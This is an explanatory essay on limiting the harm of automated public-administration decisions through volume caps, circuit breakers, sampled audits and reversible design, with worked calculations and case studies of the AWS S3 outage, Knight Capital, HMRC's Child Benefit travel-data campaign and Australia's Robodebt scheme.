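# Limiting the damage of automated decisions: caps, circuit breakers, sampled audits and reversible design

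## What the blast radius of an automated decision is

The blast radius of an automated decision is the total harm that one error can do before someone notices and stops it. The idea matters most in public administration, where agencies use software to grant benefits, assess taxes, suspend payments and raise debts, and where one fault can affect thousands of people within weeks. Proposals for limiting the harm include a weekly cap on decisions, an automatic halt, random checks by human reviewers, and a period in which the agency can reverse its decisions.

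### Decisions, rules and errors

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or sets in motion at scale, whether or not a member of staff formally confirms it. This definition includes confirmed decisions because agencies often describe a system as merely advisory when an official signs the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, though it does not class every advisory tool as an automated decision-maker. One of its examples is a tool that the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. If staff confirm nearly every recommendation, they correct few of the system's errors.

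Automation in this sense does not require artificial intelligence. Much of it runs on a rule engine, software that applies fixed, written rules to data and gives the same output for the same input. A rule might suspend a benefit whenever a person's recorded income exceeds a limit for two months running. Such a suspension is an adverse action, a decision that takes something from a person, as are denials, terminations, debts and penalties.

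How far a mistake spreads depends on how many cases the person or system making it decides. Suppose 100 clerks each decide 50 cases a week, and each decision has a 2% chance of a random error, caused by tiredness or a mistyped figure. About 100 of the 5,000 weekly decisions will be wrong, and that number will stay roughly the same from week to week. The errors will affect unrelated people in unrelated ways. If one clerk also misreads the income rule, so that 30% of her decisions are wrong, she makes 15 wrong decisions a week. A rule engine that decides all 5,000 cases with the same misreading makes 1,500.

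A systematic error is one fault in a rule, data source or model that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. A clerk's misreading can be systematic too, but it affects only the cases she handles. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, call the wider problem error replication. They argue that front-line staff limit how fast an organisation makes decisions and give each outcome a final sanity check. Software removes both safeguards, so a single error can reach the entire customer base at once. Their example is a software update that Google sent to its Nest thermostats in January 2016, which reportedly drained the batteries of many devices and left their owners without heating in midwinter.

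Human errors can be systematic too, as when a badly worded circular leads every clerk in a department astray. Caetano and colleagues point to ample evidence of bias and inconsistency in human decisions. They claim only that people sometimes see that a standard process has gone wrong and depart from it, which causes trouble in some cases and limits damage in others. Software may well make fewer mistakes overall because it does not tire, but the mistakes that remain all go the same way. Systematic errors are easier for the agency to correct, because a single repair ends them and, if the records are good, staff can search them for everyone affected, whereas random errors leave no such pattern to search for.

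### From explosives to software

Software engineers use "blast radius" for how much a single failure can damage. The term originally meant the distance from an explosion within which the blast does damage, which US Department of Defense safety standards relate to the weight of explosive stored in one place. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List*, which proposes replacements for loaded technical terms, objects to "blast radius" because of its origin in warfare and suggests "extent" or "affected components". Both are plainer, but neither has displaced the original.

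Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, describes an example in its *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. On 28 February 2017 an employee trying to fix a slow billing process ran a command to remove a few servers from the S3 storage service. Because of a wrong input, it removed far more. Two subsystems on which the whole service depended then needed a full restart, and the service took a little over four hours to recover. For the first two of those hours AWS could not update its public status page, because the page's control panel relied on S3.

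AWS responded by limiting the damage that a mistyped number can cause. The tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. The company also brought forward work on splitting the service into small partitions, or cells, "to reduce blast radius".

AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* traces the idea of a cell to a ship's bulkheads, the walls that confine a flood to one compartment. Google engineers Anand and Lunney (2025) apply the same idea to software changes in *Avoid global outages by partitioning cloud applications to reduce blast radius*. They recommend dividing an application so that one faulty change does not take it down worldwide. Chaos engineering is the practice of causing small failures on purpose to see how a system copes, and *Principles of Chaos Engineering* makes engineers responsible for containing the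 fallout. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a book chapter on the same practice, opens with the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which began as a test of backup power for the coolant pumps. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, apply the term "blast radius" to AI agents and propose nested limits, including rate limits and budget caps, on the damage any single action can cause.

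In a set of slides, AWS (2025) defines the blast radius as "the maximum impact that might be sustained" in a failure. For decisions about people, the definition also has to include how long the failure lasts. Customers notice a storage outage within minutes, but a wrongful suspension looks exactly like a rightful one in the agency's records, and often in the letter too, so the fault can continue for weeks.

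### Size and probability

Blast radius measures how much harm an error does if it happens. It is a separate quantity from the chance that the error happens at all, and a rare fault can have a very large one. The distinction is routine in reliability engineering. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, describes how he and his colleagues at Google first sorted their customers' risks into a grid of likelihood against impact. Most risks landed in the same cell, and nobody could say whether a rare catastrophe should rank above a frequent nuisance. They turned to expected loss instead:

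expected annual loss = (time to detect + time to repair) × (365.25 ÷ days between failures) × share of users affected

The middle factor is the frequency. Without it, the expression gives the size of one failure.

Expected loss is a sensible way to rank engineering work, but it can give the same score to a frequent small fault and a rare large one, which affect people differently. In an invented benefits system, one fault wrongly suspends 50 people's benefits every month, and another wrongly suspends 12,000 people's benefits once in twenty years. Each averages 600 wrongful suspensions a year, but the large fault could go nineteen years without occurring, which would give the agency no warning. An appeals office with the staff for 50 cases a month could keep up with the small fault, but the large one would overwhelm it, and people would wait far longer for their money.

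Working on size separately is also practical because likelihood is hard to estimate. Brown concedes that estimates of likelihood often rest on intuition and experience, and he asks only that they come within an order of magnitude of the truth. An agency has even less to go on with a fault that nobody has imagined yet, but it can still decide in advance how many letters its system may send in a week.

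### The formula

For a steady stream of decisions, the number of people whom one fault reaches follows from four quantities:

wrong decisions = decisions per week × share wrong × (weeks to notice + weeks to stop)

The harm follows from that number and two more:

harm = wrong decisions × loss per person × irreversible share of the loss

The time to notice runs from the first wrong decision until someone able to act knows of the fault, so a complaint that sits with a call centre does not end it. Brown ends his time to detect at nearly the same point, when the problem reaches "someone (or something) capable of remediating it". The time to notice can be long. HM Revenue & Customs, the UK tax authority, began a Child Benefit campaign in August 2025 without an early payroll check, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit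 fraud*. It learned in mid-October that the campaign was catching people in error, according to a ministerial answer reprinted as Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026). The time to stop runs from when someone able to act knows of the fault until the last wrong decision goes out.

Suppose a rule engine issues 5,000 benefit suspensions a week and a faulty data source makes 30% of them wrong. The agency takes six weeks to notice the fault and two more to stop it, so the fault produces 5,000 × 0.30 × 8 = 12,000 wrongful suspensions. If a cap had limited the engine to 500 suspensions a week, the same fault would have produced 1,200. If each person loses £400 on average and a quarter of that cannot be recovered (such as late-payment charges or interest on a loan taken out to cover the gap), the irreversible loss is £1.2 million without the cap and £120,000 with it.

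Each term has a different remedy.

| Term | Invented case | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per week | 5,000 | A volume cap: a fixed upper limit on decisions, or money, per period or batch |
| Share wrong | 30% | Better rules and data, and testing before launch |
| Weeks to notice | 6 | A sampled audit: people re-examine decisions drawn at random |
| Weeks to stop | 2 | A circuit breaker: an automatic halt when a measured signal passes a preset limit |
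| Loss per person | £400 | A limit on what one person can lose |
| Irreversible share | 25% | Reversible-first design: steps that the agency can undo come before those it cannot |

An error budget is the amount of failure agreed for the whole product over a period. Once the agency has used it up, changes or expansion stop.

Because volume, loss per person and the irreversible share multiply, a tenfold cut in any of them reduces the harm tenfold. The time to notice a fault and the time to stop it add together, so shortening one leaves the harm done during the other. A breaker that cut the time to stop from two weeks to zero but didn't shorten the time to notice would still leave 9,000 of the 12,000 wrongful suspensions. An audit that found the fault after one week would leave 4,500. A breaker prevents more harm when its own signal reveals the fault, because it then shortens both times.

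The formula also treats its terms as independent, which they often are not. Suppose the agency in the invented case learns of faults only from complaints, and it takes 9,000 wrongful suspensions to produce enough complaints to reveal the fault. Under the cap, the engine makes 150 wrongful suspensions a week, so the complaints would take sixty weeks to build up. With two more weeks to stop the engine, the total is 9,300, and the cap prevents far less harm than the simple calculation suggested. A random sample of fixed size avoids this problem because it measures the share of decisions that are wrong, which is 30% with or without the cap. A cap only slows the damage, so someone still has to check the decisions while it is in place.

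### Two cases that strain it

Some decisions are issued all at once rather than in a stream. Suppose the agency sends 40,000 suspension letters in one night, again with 30% of them wrong. By morning there are 12,000 wrongful suspensions, as many as the weekly stream produced in eight weeks. Neither a quick audit nor a quick halt can reduce that number, which is the batch size times the share wrong. Exam results also reach a whole cohort together, so the time to notice an error hardly affects how many people get a wrong result. In 2020 the English regulator Ofqual standardised grades with an algorithm that, according to the EDPS, gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. That figure is not an error rate, since teachers can be generous.

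Time still matters in a batch, but it enters through the second line of the formula. A family whose payment has stopped loses more each week until the agency restores it. The agency can reduce the number of people affected only before it sends the letters. It could send 2,000 letters first and check the results before sending more, which would limit the damage from the same fault to 600 people. AWS made the same kind of change when it slowed down its removal tool.

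When software perfectly applies an unlawful rule, the share of decisions that are wrong depends on the standard used to judge them. Caetano and colleagues treat Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients by matching tax and benefit data, as an example. Reviewers who check each decision against the rule will find no errors, while a court that checks the rule against the statute may find every decision unlawful, even where the person did owe the money. Audits against the rule therefore never detect the problem, and a circuit breaker that relies on their results never trips. Caetano and colleagues observe that in an office staffed by people, a subordinate may recognise an unlawful instruction and report it. Automation leaves fewer people in a position to do so.

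If the invented agency ran such a rule for two years at 5,000 decisions a week, it would make 520,000 unlawful decisions. The cap of 500 a week would reduce that to 52,000, because a cap limits wrong decisions whatever their cause. That would still affect a great many people, and the only way to reduce the number much further is to stop the rule sooner. This requires someone to check the rule itself against the law and have the authority to withdraw it.

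## Volume caps: limiting how many decisions a system may issue

A volume cap is a hard limit, so once a system reaches it, the next case has to wait. A weekly figure that staff may exceed when busy is only a forecast. A cap applies to all decisions, so it delays correct ones along with wrong ones.

Caps differ in what they count. A cap per period, such as 500 suspensions a week, resets when each period ends. A cap per batch allows a set number, such as 2,000 letters, and no more until an official approves the next batch. A cap on money limits the total value of the debts raised or payments stopped. This matters where a few cases are very large, because a cap on the number of decisions would count a mistaken demand for £5 million as only one.

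A cap on unresolved cases limits how many people can be waiting for an answer at once. When the agency reaches it, it can open a new case only after staff have closed an old one, which ties the volume to the number of people staff can answer. A standard result in queueing theory gives the size of the limit:

unresolved cases = cases closed per week × average weeks of waiting

If staff close 300 cases a week and the agency wants people to wait four weeks on average, it can allow 1,200 open cases at a time. If illness cuts closures to 100 a week, new cases also fall to 100 a week. Under a cap of 300 new cases a week, the backlog would grow by 200 cases a week.

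### Knight Capital's position limit

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault that lasted 45 minutes. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, the fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched the old code on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the function that counted how many shares the old code had traded, so the old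 code could no longer detect when an order was complete.

When the market opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out small orders for each of them, producing 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the unwanted positions collected, but nobody had connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The firm relied on staff watching a monitoring screen, which did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account also held positions from other sources. One attempted repair made matters worse because technicians removed the new code from the seven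 healthy servers, which activated the old code on those too.

Knight therefore noticed within minutes that something was wrong and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop it. An enforced limit would have taken effect while the technicians were still searching. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and at that rate a position capped at $2 million would have lost about $140,000.

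Where a limit applies matters as much as its size. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, and the 212 orders were ordinary at that point. The SEC found that the firm had no adequate control over the router's output, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A benefits agency can make the same mistake by limiting the number of records it sends for matching but not the number of suspensions that follow.

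### What the market access rule requires

By the time of the loss, the SEC already had a rule meant to prevent it. The market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject an order if it would take the broker, or any one customer, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The size limits can apply to a single order or to all the orders in a short period. The aggregate thresholds exist to catch software that splits a huge purchase into small orders, which can each pass the single-order checks.

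The SEC lets each broker set the figures, but the broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

An equivalent rule for an agency would count every adverse action when it takes effect and refuse any over the limit. Knight's owners bore most of the loss, so the firm had its own reason to set a low threshold. But when an agency wrongly suspends a benefit, the family bears the first loss, so the agency has less reason to choose a low limit unless someone outside the campaign insists on one.

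### HMRC's travel-data campaign

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but some keep claiming after they move abroad. In 2024 HMRC began using Home Office travel records to look for them. The records come mainly from details that airlines collect before departure, so they include people who booked a flight but never took it. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records alone could not establish residence. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

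HMRC started with a pilot between March and December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Staff removed 79 for reasons such as a claimant's death, and another 527 because payroll records showed them still working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656, an average of about 85 a week, and asked them for proof of residence. It found 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible. An earlier ministerial answer, on Parallel Parliament, had put the number of eligible claimants at 933, compared with the 1,411 that the National Audit Office later reported.

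For the wider campaign, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end of each enquiry. Reading payroll records takes judgement, and the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time. A workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff chose the new order in May 2025, which temporary staff could manage. Nobody formally assessed the risk. HMRC also sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office searched a longer period of travel than in the pilot.

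HMRC opened roughly 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August and early September 2025, and suspended the payments each time. It began opening more in mid-September, and opened 5,240 in the week of 20 October. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of that month, after suspending payments to 23,794 people. As of April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them were eligible, including 5,327 cleared by a simplified payroll check.

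HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end entitlement. Staff made each suspension, following guidance and considering circumstances such as a request for more time. The suspensions still fit the broad definition of an automated decision, because a computer match between two sets of records triggered them at scale. Human involvement did not hold the volume down, since temporary staff could open thousands of enquiries a week. Deciding them was much slower, according to the National Audit Office's weekly figures. The closures in the table are calculated by subtraction from the National Audit Office's counts of new and open enquiries.

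| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Closed | Open | Calls from claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 47 | 1,755 | 141 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 155 | 3,038 | 132 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 306 | 5,252 | 403 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 191 | 8,668 | 1,131 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 185 | 12,507 | 1,486 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 256 | 16,850 | 2,156 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 321 | 21,769 | 2,798 |
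| 27 October | 743 | 2,508 | 20,004 | 3,205 |

Until the last week of October, staff never closed more than about 320 enquiries in a week. At that pace, the 21,769 open enquiries would have taken more than a year to clear. Some of the delay was unavoidable because claimants had a month to send their evidence. Closures rose sharply only when HMRC brought back the payroll check for the open enquiries and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

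### What a cap would have changed

HMRC had opened 1,999 enquiries by 15 September. If it had kept to 300 new ones a week from then and still stopped at the end of October, seven more weeks would have added 2,100. The total would have been about 4,100 instead of the 24,170 in the weekly figures, which include some 370 late enquiries that HMRC opened without suspending payments. If 59% of the people affected had still been eligible, about 2,400 eligible families would have temporarily lost their payments, compared with about 14,200.

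A cap on unresolved cases would have had a similar effect. With a limit of 2,000 open enquiries, HMRC could have opened at most about 3,700 by 26 October, assuming staff closed no more cases than they did. Keeping the payroll check would have helped less. The check HMRC later ran cleared 5,327 people, but it tended to favour the claimant. Even in the pilot, with a stricter check at the start, nearly two in five of the people whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible.

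Much of the cap's benefit would have come after HMRC knew about the problem. HMRC became aware around mid-October that it needed to act, but the busiest week of the campaign began on 20 October. HMRC opened about 6,000 enquiries from that date, a quarter of the total. The cap would have limited these to 600 without anyone having to make a decision during the crisis.

### Fewer cases, fewer complaints

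The calculation assumes that HMRC would have noticed the fault at the same time, which is doubtful. Claimants' calls and letters from MPs alerted HMRC, and a smaller campaign would have produced fewer of both. The first seven weeks were in effect a low-volume trial, in which HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries and received about 500 calls. It then expanded the campaign.

A pessimistic version of the calculation supposes that HMRC could not have noticed until it had opened as many enquiries as it really had by 12 October, about 13,600. At 300 a week, that would have taken until June 2026. With two more weeks to stop, the total would have been about 14,200. That is still fewer than 24,170, but the saving comes only from the last two weeks, and some families would have spent the winter and spring going through a faulty process that nobody had yet questioned. The true effect of a cap probably lies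 between 4,100 and 14,200 enquiries. It could be nearer the lower figure, because HMRC expected more calls as it expanded and a steady weekly volume would have made the rise harder to explain away. (Control charts, which flag readings outside a process's normal range, are one way to judge such figures.)

The pilot had a similar problem. People who flew out of Northern Ireland, came back through Dublin and crossed the land border looked as though they had never returned. An HMRC official told MPs that the number of cases, apparently those in the pilot, may have been too small to reveal this, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. This explanation is only partly convincing. In the wider campaign, 826 enquiries concerned people in Northern Ireland, and HMRC confirmed 744 of them (90%) as eligible. At the same share, the pilot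 would have included about 125 such people, enough for a high rate of eligible claimants to stand out once someone sorted the results by region. The real number may have been lower, because the payroll check would have removed some of them first.

Low volume therefore hides a fault mainly from people who wait for complaints. It also makes a thorough search for faults practical. When HMRC restarted the campaign in March 2026, it capped new enquiries at 50 a week. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff telephoned and texted claimants to check whether they understood the letters. This would not have been feasible with 5,240 new cases a week. HMRC also restored the payroll check and gave people a month to reply before it suspended anything. In the second half of April, it raised the cap to 100 a week.

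### The price of a cap

Many of the suspensions were justified. By April 2026 HMRC had found about 9,000 of the 23,794 claimants (38%) ineligible, and it credited the campaign with £60 million in gross savings. That was less than half the £128 million it had assumed for the first year, but still a large sum for a few months' work.

With a cap of 300 a week, HMRC would have reached about 1,600 of those ineligible claimants by the end of October and still been paying about 7,500. An average family has 1.7 children in the scheme and receives about £40 a week at 2026–27 rates, so each week of delay would have cost roughly £300,000, some of which HMRC could have recovered later as overpayments. The cap would also have spared about 11,800 eligible families a suspension that withheld about £470,000 from them each week. The two sums are hard to compare because HMRC later repaid the withheld money,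 though repayment does not fully make up for missed rent. As of April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

The restart figures would be far too low as a permanent limit. At 100 a week, 23,794 enquiries would take more than four and a half years. HMRC had planned to identify around 75,000 ineligible claims over five years, and even if half of its enquiries found one, it would need to open nearly 600 a week. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told the Treasury Committee in September that the low-volume phase had ended and that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries between March and 27 July. A steady 100 a week from mid-April would have produced fewer than 2,000, so HMRC must have raised the rate well above that. Marks also expects the campaign to save less than the government's 2024 estimate of £350 million.

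### Whether a cap only slows a fault

Critics can fairly object that a weekly cap leaves the fault in place. A system that issues 50 wrong suspensions a week will have issued 2,600 after a year. The size of the cap should therefore reflect how long the agency takes to find a fault. An agency can work backwards from the harm it is prepared to accept:

weekly cap = most wrongful decisions it will accept ÷ (weeks to notice + weeks to stop)

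If an agency will accept at most 1,000 wrongful suspensions and needs eight weeks to notice and stop a fault, its cap is 125 suspensions a week. This assumes that every decision is wrong. An agency that felt sure of its rule could divide 125 by the share of decisions it expected to be wrong and get a higher cap, but the most damaging faults are usually the ones that made that estimate wrong. The calculation also fails if the agency depends on complaints to notice faults.

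A batch cap answers the objection better because it stops the process until someone approves the next batch. HMRC could have treated its first 2,000 enquiries as a batch and waited for the outcomes. Claimants had a month to respond, so most replies would have arrived by mid-October, about when HMRC actually discovered the problem. Instead, it began to expand in mid-September, when staff had closed only about 250 enquiries, too few to judge the new process by. By 19 October it had opened more than 18,000.

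A campaign's outcomes can't be judged until nearly all its cases have closed, because easy cases close first. Marks's letter gives the share of the first campaign's closed cases that HMRC had found ineligible as 8% in November, 27% in January and 41% in February. The payroll check and the telephone calls cleared eligible people quickly, while HMRC took longer to establish that someone had left the country. The November figures alone would have made the campaign look nearly worthless. Marks also compares an ineligible share of almost half in the restart with 39% in the first campaign, but HMRC had closed only about 650 of the 4,100 new enquiries, so the final share could be quite different.

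Someone also has to control the limit. An official who approves each batch without reading the results turns a batch cap back into a weekly cap, and an official whose campaign is behind schedule has a reason to do that. HMRC has given decisions about higher volumes to a new working group led by its directors, which is supposed to base them on the outcomes of the cases in the restart.

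## Savings targets and quotas: when the volume is a minimum

A savings target is an amount of money that an agency commits to save by a given date, and a volume quota is a number of decisions that it commits to make. Both are minimums, whereas a cap is a maximum. Governments usually set them before a new process has run at full scale, when nobody knows how many of its decisions will be wrong.

A savings target implies a quota:

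decisions needed = savings target ÷ average saving per decision

Suppose an agency promises to save £10 million and expects each review of a benefit claim to save £500. It needs 20,000 reviews. If many of the reviews turn out to be mistaken and the average saving falls to £250, it needs 40,000. The agency then has to speed up to meet its target, even though slowing down would limit the harm from further mistakes.

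### Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was a public inquiry into the Australian welfare debt scheme, held after the scheme ended. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the inquiry's overview.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, had compared recipients' declared income with tax records for years. Its officers used to review the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment. Before the department raised a debt, an officer contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

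Robodebt removed most of this work. The software sent recipients the annual income their employer had reported and told them to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the figure, it spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, and could add a 10% penalty. People who disagreed had to find their own evidence, sometimes from five years earlier.

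In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. It raises a debt of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

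Australian law based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with that law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 left out averaging and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior DHS official had deliberately misled DSS colleagues about whether the scheme would use averaging.

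The government included the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. DHS planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and save A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them all. The government later added more financial years, and the planned savings came to A$4.7 billion, according to the news agency AAP.

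DHS could have learned about the errors before the launch. Only about 40% of recipients in its 2015 pilots made contact, so the department would have had to average the income of the rest. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the inquiry concluded that 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. DHS launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot. It went from a final trial group of around 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

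| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal |
| 2015 | Most people in the pilots did not respond | Launched without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts | Defended the scheme in the media |
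| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme | Misled him about the 2014 advice |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members set aside debts based on averaging | Reworked those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found averaging impermissible | Never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence | Stopped relying on averaging alone two months later |

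On 19 November 2019, the minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a call for a royal commission, put the number of people with such debts at about 433,000. According to AAP, the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The inquiry knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after DHS raised alleged debts against them.

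### What a pause costs

Once a government has included a saving in its budget, it plans its other spending around the lower figure. If the agency pauses its reviews, someone has to explain the shortfall. On Robodebt's original figures, a week's 20,000 reviews were worth about A$25 million, so each week's pause delayed that much of the forecast saving. Careful checking could reduce the saving even more. If officers had checked every file and found that half of the expected debts did not exist, half of the forecast saving would have disappeared.

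Karen Harfield, who managed compliance at DHS, told the inquiry that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more reviews (The New Daily, 2022). The inquiry found that decision-makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. In 2016 they reported unprecedented numbers of reviews to the minister and left out the problems staff had raised. DHS hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help fix the scheme. A PwC witness later agreed that there had been clear evidence that the scheme would miss its savings (The New Daily, 2023). The department never took delivery of PwC's critical report.

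The inquiry judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, about four months after the full launch, but averaging continued for almost three more years. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, but resumed it after the Ombudsman reported in April that it was consistent with the law.

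The target was only part of the reason. The same investigation also blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, a rushed timetable, and a manager's unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver the scheme within the original cost predictions. After 2017, officials also had a reason unrelated to the budget not to admit that averaging was unlawful, because doing so would have exposed some of their own breaches of the public service's code of conduct. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) found 97 such breaches by 12 current and former officials.

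### New Zealand's automation package

New Zealand's government included savings from automation in its 2025 budget. The Ministry of Social Development's *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes* puts operating savings at NZ$21.2 million in 2026/27, NZ$52.6 million in 2027/28 and NZ$84.2 million in 2028/29. The total after small initial costs is NZ$157.9 million. The ministry also expected to spend NZ$8.3 million on capital.

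The ministry plans to introduce the changes in stages between March 2026 and September 2027. Software can start a review, request information, confirm someone's eligibility and, in some circumstances, stop a benefit. The package also returns some decisions to staff, including those on emergency grants for food and dental care.

The package also serves a second target of having 50,000 fewer people on Jobseeker Support, the main unemployment benefit, by 2030. The Cabinet paper *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Regulations 2025* (Office of the Minister for Social Development and Employment, 2025) presents regular reviews of people's entitlements as support for that target. It requires a review at least every 52 weeks for five types of payment, none of which is Jobseeker Support. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) argues instead that the package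 helps because automation frees staff to talk to people about finding work. On this account, the package can help meet the target without anyone wrongly losing a benefit.

If the savings forecast includes lower benefit payments, it still depends on the results of the reviews. The ministry expects reviews to increase some payments and to reduce or stop others, but its published table gives only the net saving, without separating benefits from staff costs. The ministry acknowledges in its impact statement that the data behind automated decisions may be inaccurate and that it could not fully quantify the effects of several options. A ministry panel found that the analysis behind the mandatory reviews only partially met the required standard.

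One part of the design resembles Robodebt. For medical reviews, the ministry prefers to let software stop a person's benefit if they neither send a medical certificate in time nor contact the ministry with a good reason. The impact statement recognises that some disabled people may find the deadline difficult, and staff can extend it. However, New Zealand's parliament passed a law in May 2026 to allow wider use of automated decisions, according to the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), whereas Australian officials hid the need for legislation. The ministry's standard also requires a person to review any automated decision that someone challenges. The savings are far smaller than Robodebt's, but in 2028/29 each week's delay would still cost the budget about NZ$1.6 million.

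### Does a target cause errors?

The argument that it does has four steps:

1. The government fixes the saving before anyone has measured the error rate.
2. If the process makes more errors than expected, correct decisions alone will not produce the saving.
3. Checks take up staff time and cancel some of the savings, so managers under pressure cut them.
4. Wrong decisions that nobody contests then count as savings, which hides the shortfall.

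Defenders of targets reply that overpayments are real losses. Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved Robodebt's development, told the inquiry that officials had estimated overpayments at around 3.6% of annual payments, according to a transcript on the blog North Coast Voices. HMRC's campaign made errors but also found thousands of ineligible claimants. Without a target, managers who risk criticism for every wrongful suspension might do little about such losses.

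This is a good reason to forecast savings, and a finance ministry needs a forecast anyway. But a forecast can be revised when evidence arrives, as HMRC's was. It becomes a quota when managers have to make up any shortfall, whatever its cause. Governments can therefore choose not to take the first step.

The size of the loss is also little evidence of how well a particular method finds it. Even if 3.6% of payments were wrong, averaging could still lead to accusations against the wrong people. The inquiry thought DHS's earlier reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money for the years in question, leaving the department less to recover than it had assumed.

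The Robodebt evidence is strongest for the third step. The inquiry described keeping staff out of the process as critical to the predicted savings. DHS left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. Defenders can fairly say that some checks cost more than they save. Agencies also drop checks for other reasons. HMRC, for example, moved its payroll check because experienced staff were not available.

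People could appeal against a Robodebt decision, but errors could go uncontested because the notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the debt, and some recipients had moved and never received them. Until the government refunded the A$746 million, that money looked like recovered overpayments.

### Banning quotas and delaying savings

The US Congress restricted enforcement quotas in the Internal Revenue Service Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, may not use records of enforcement results to evaluate its employees or to set production goals for them. It must also assess employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly. Managers certify each quarter that they have complied.

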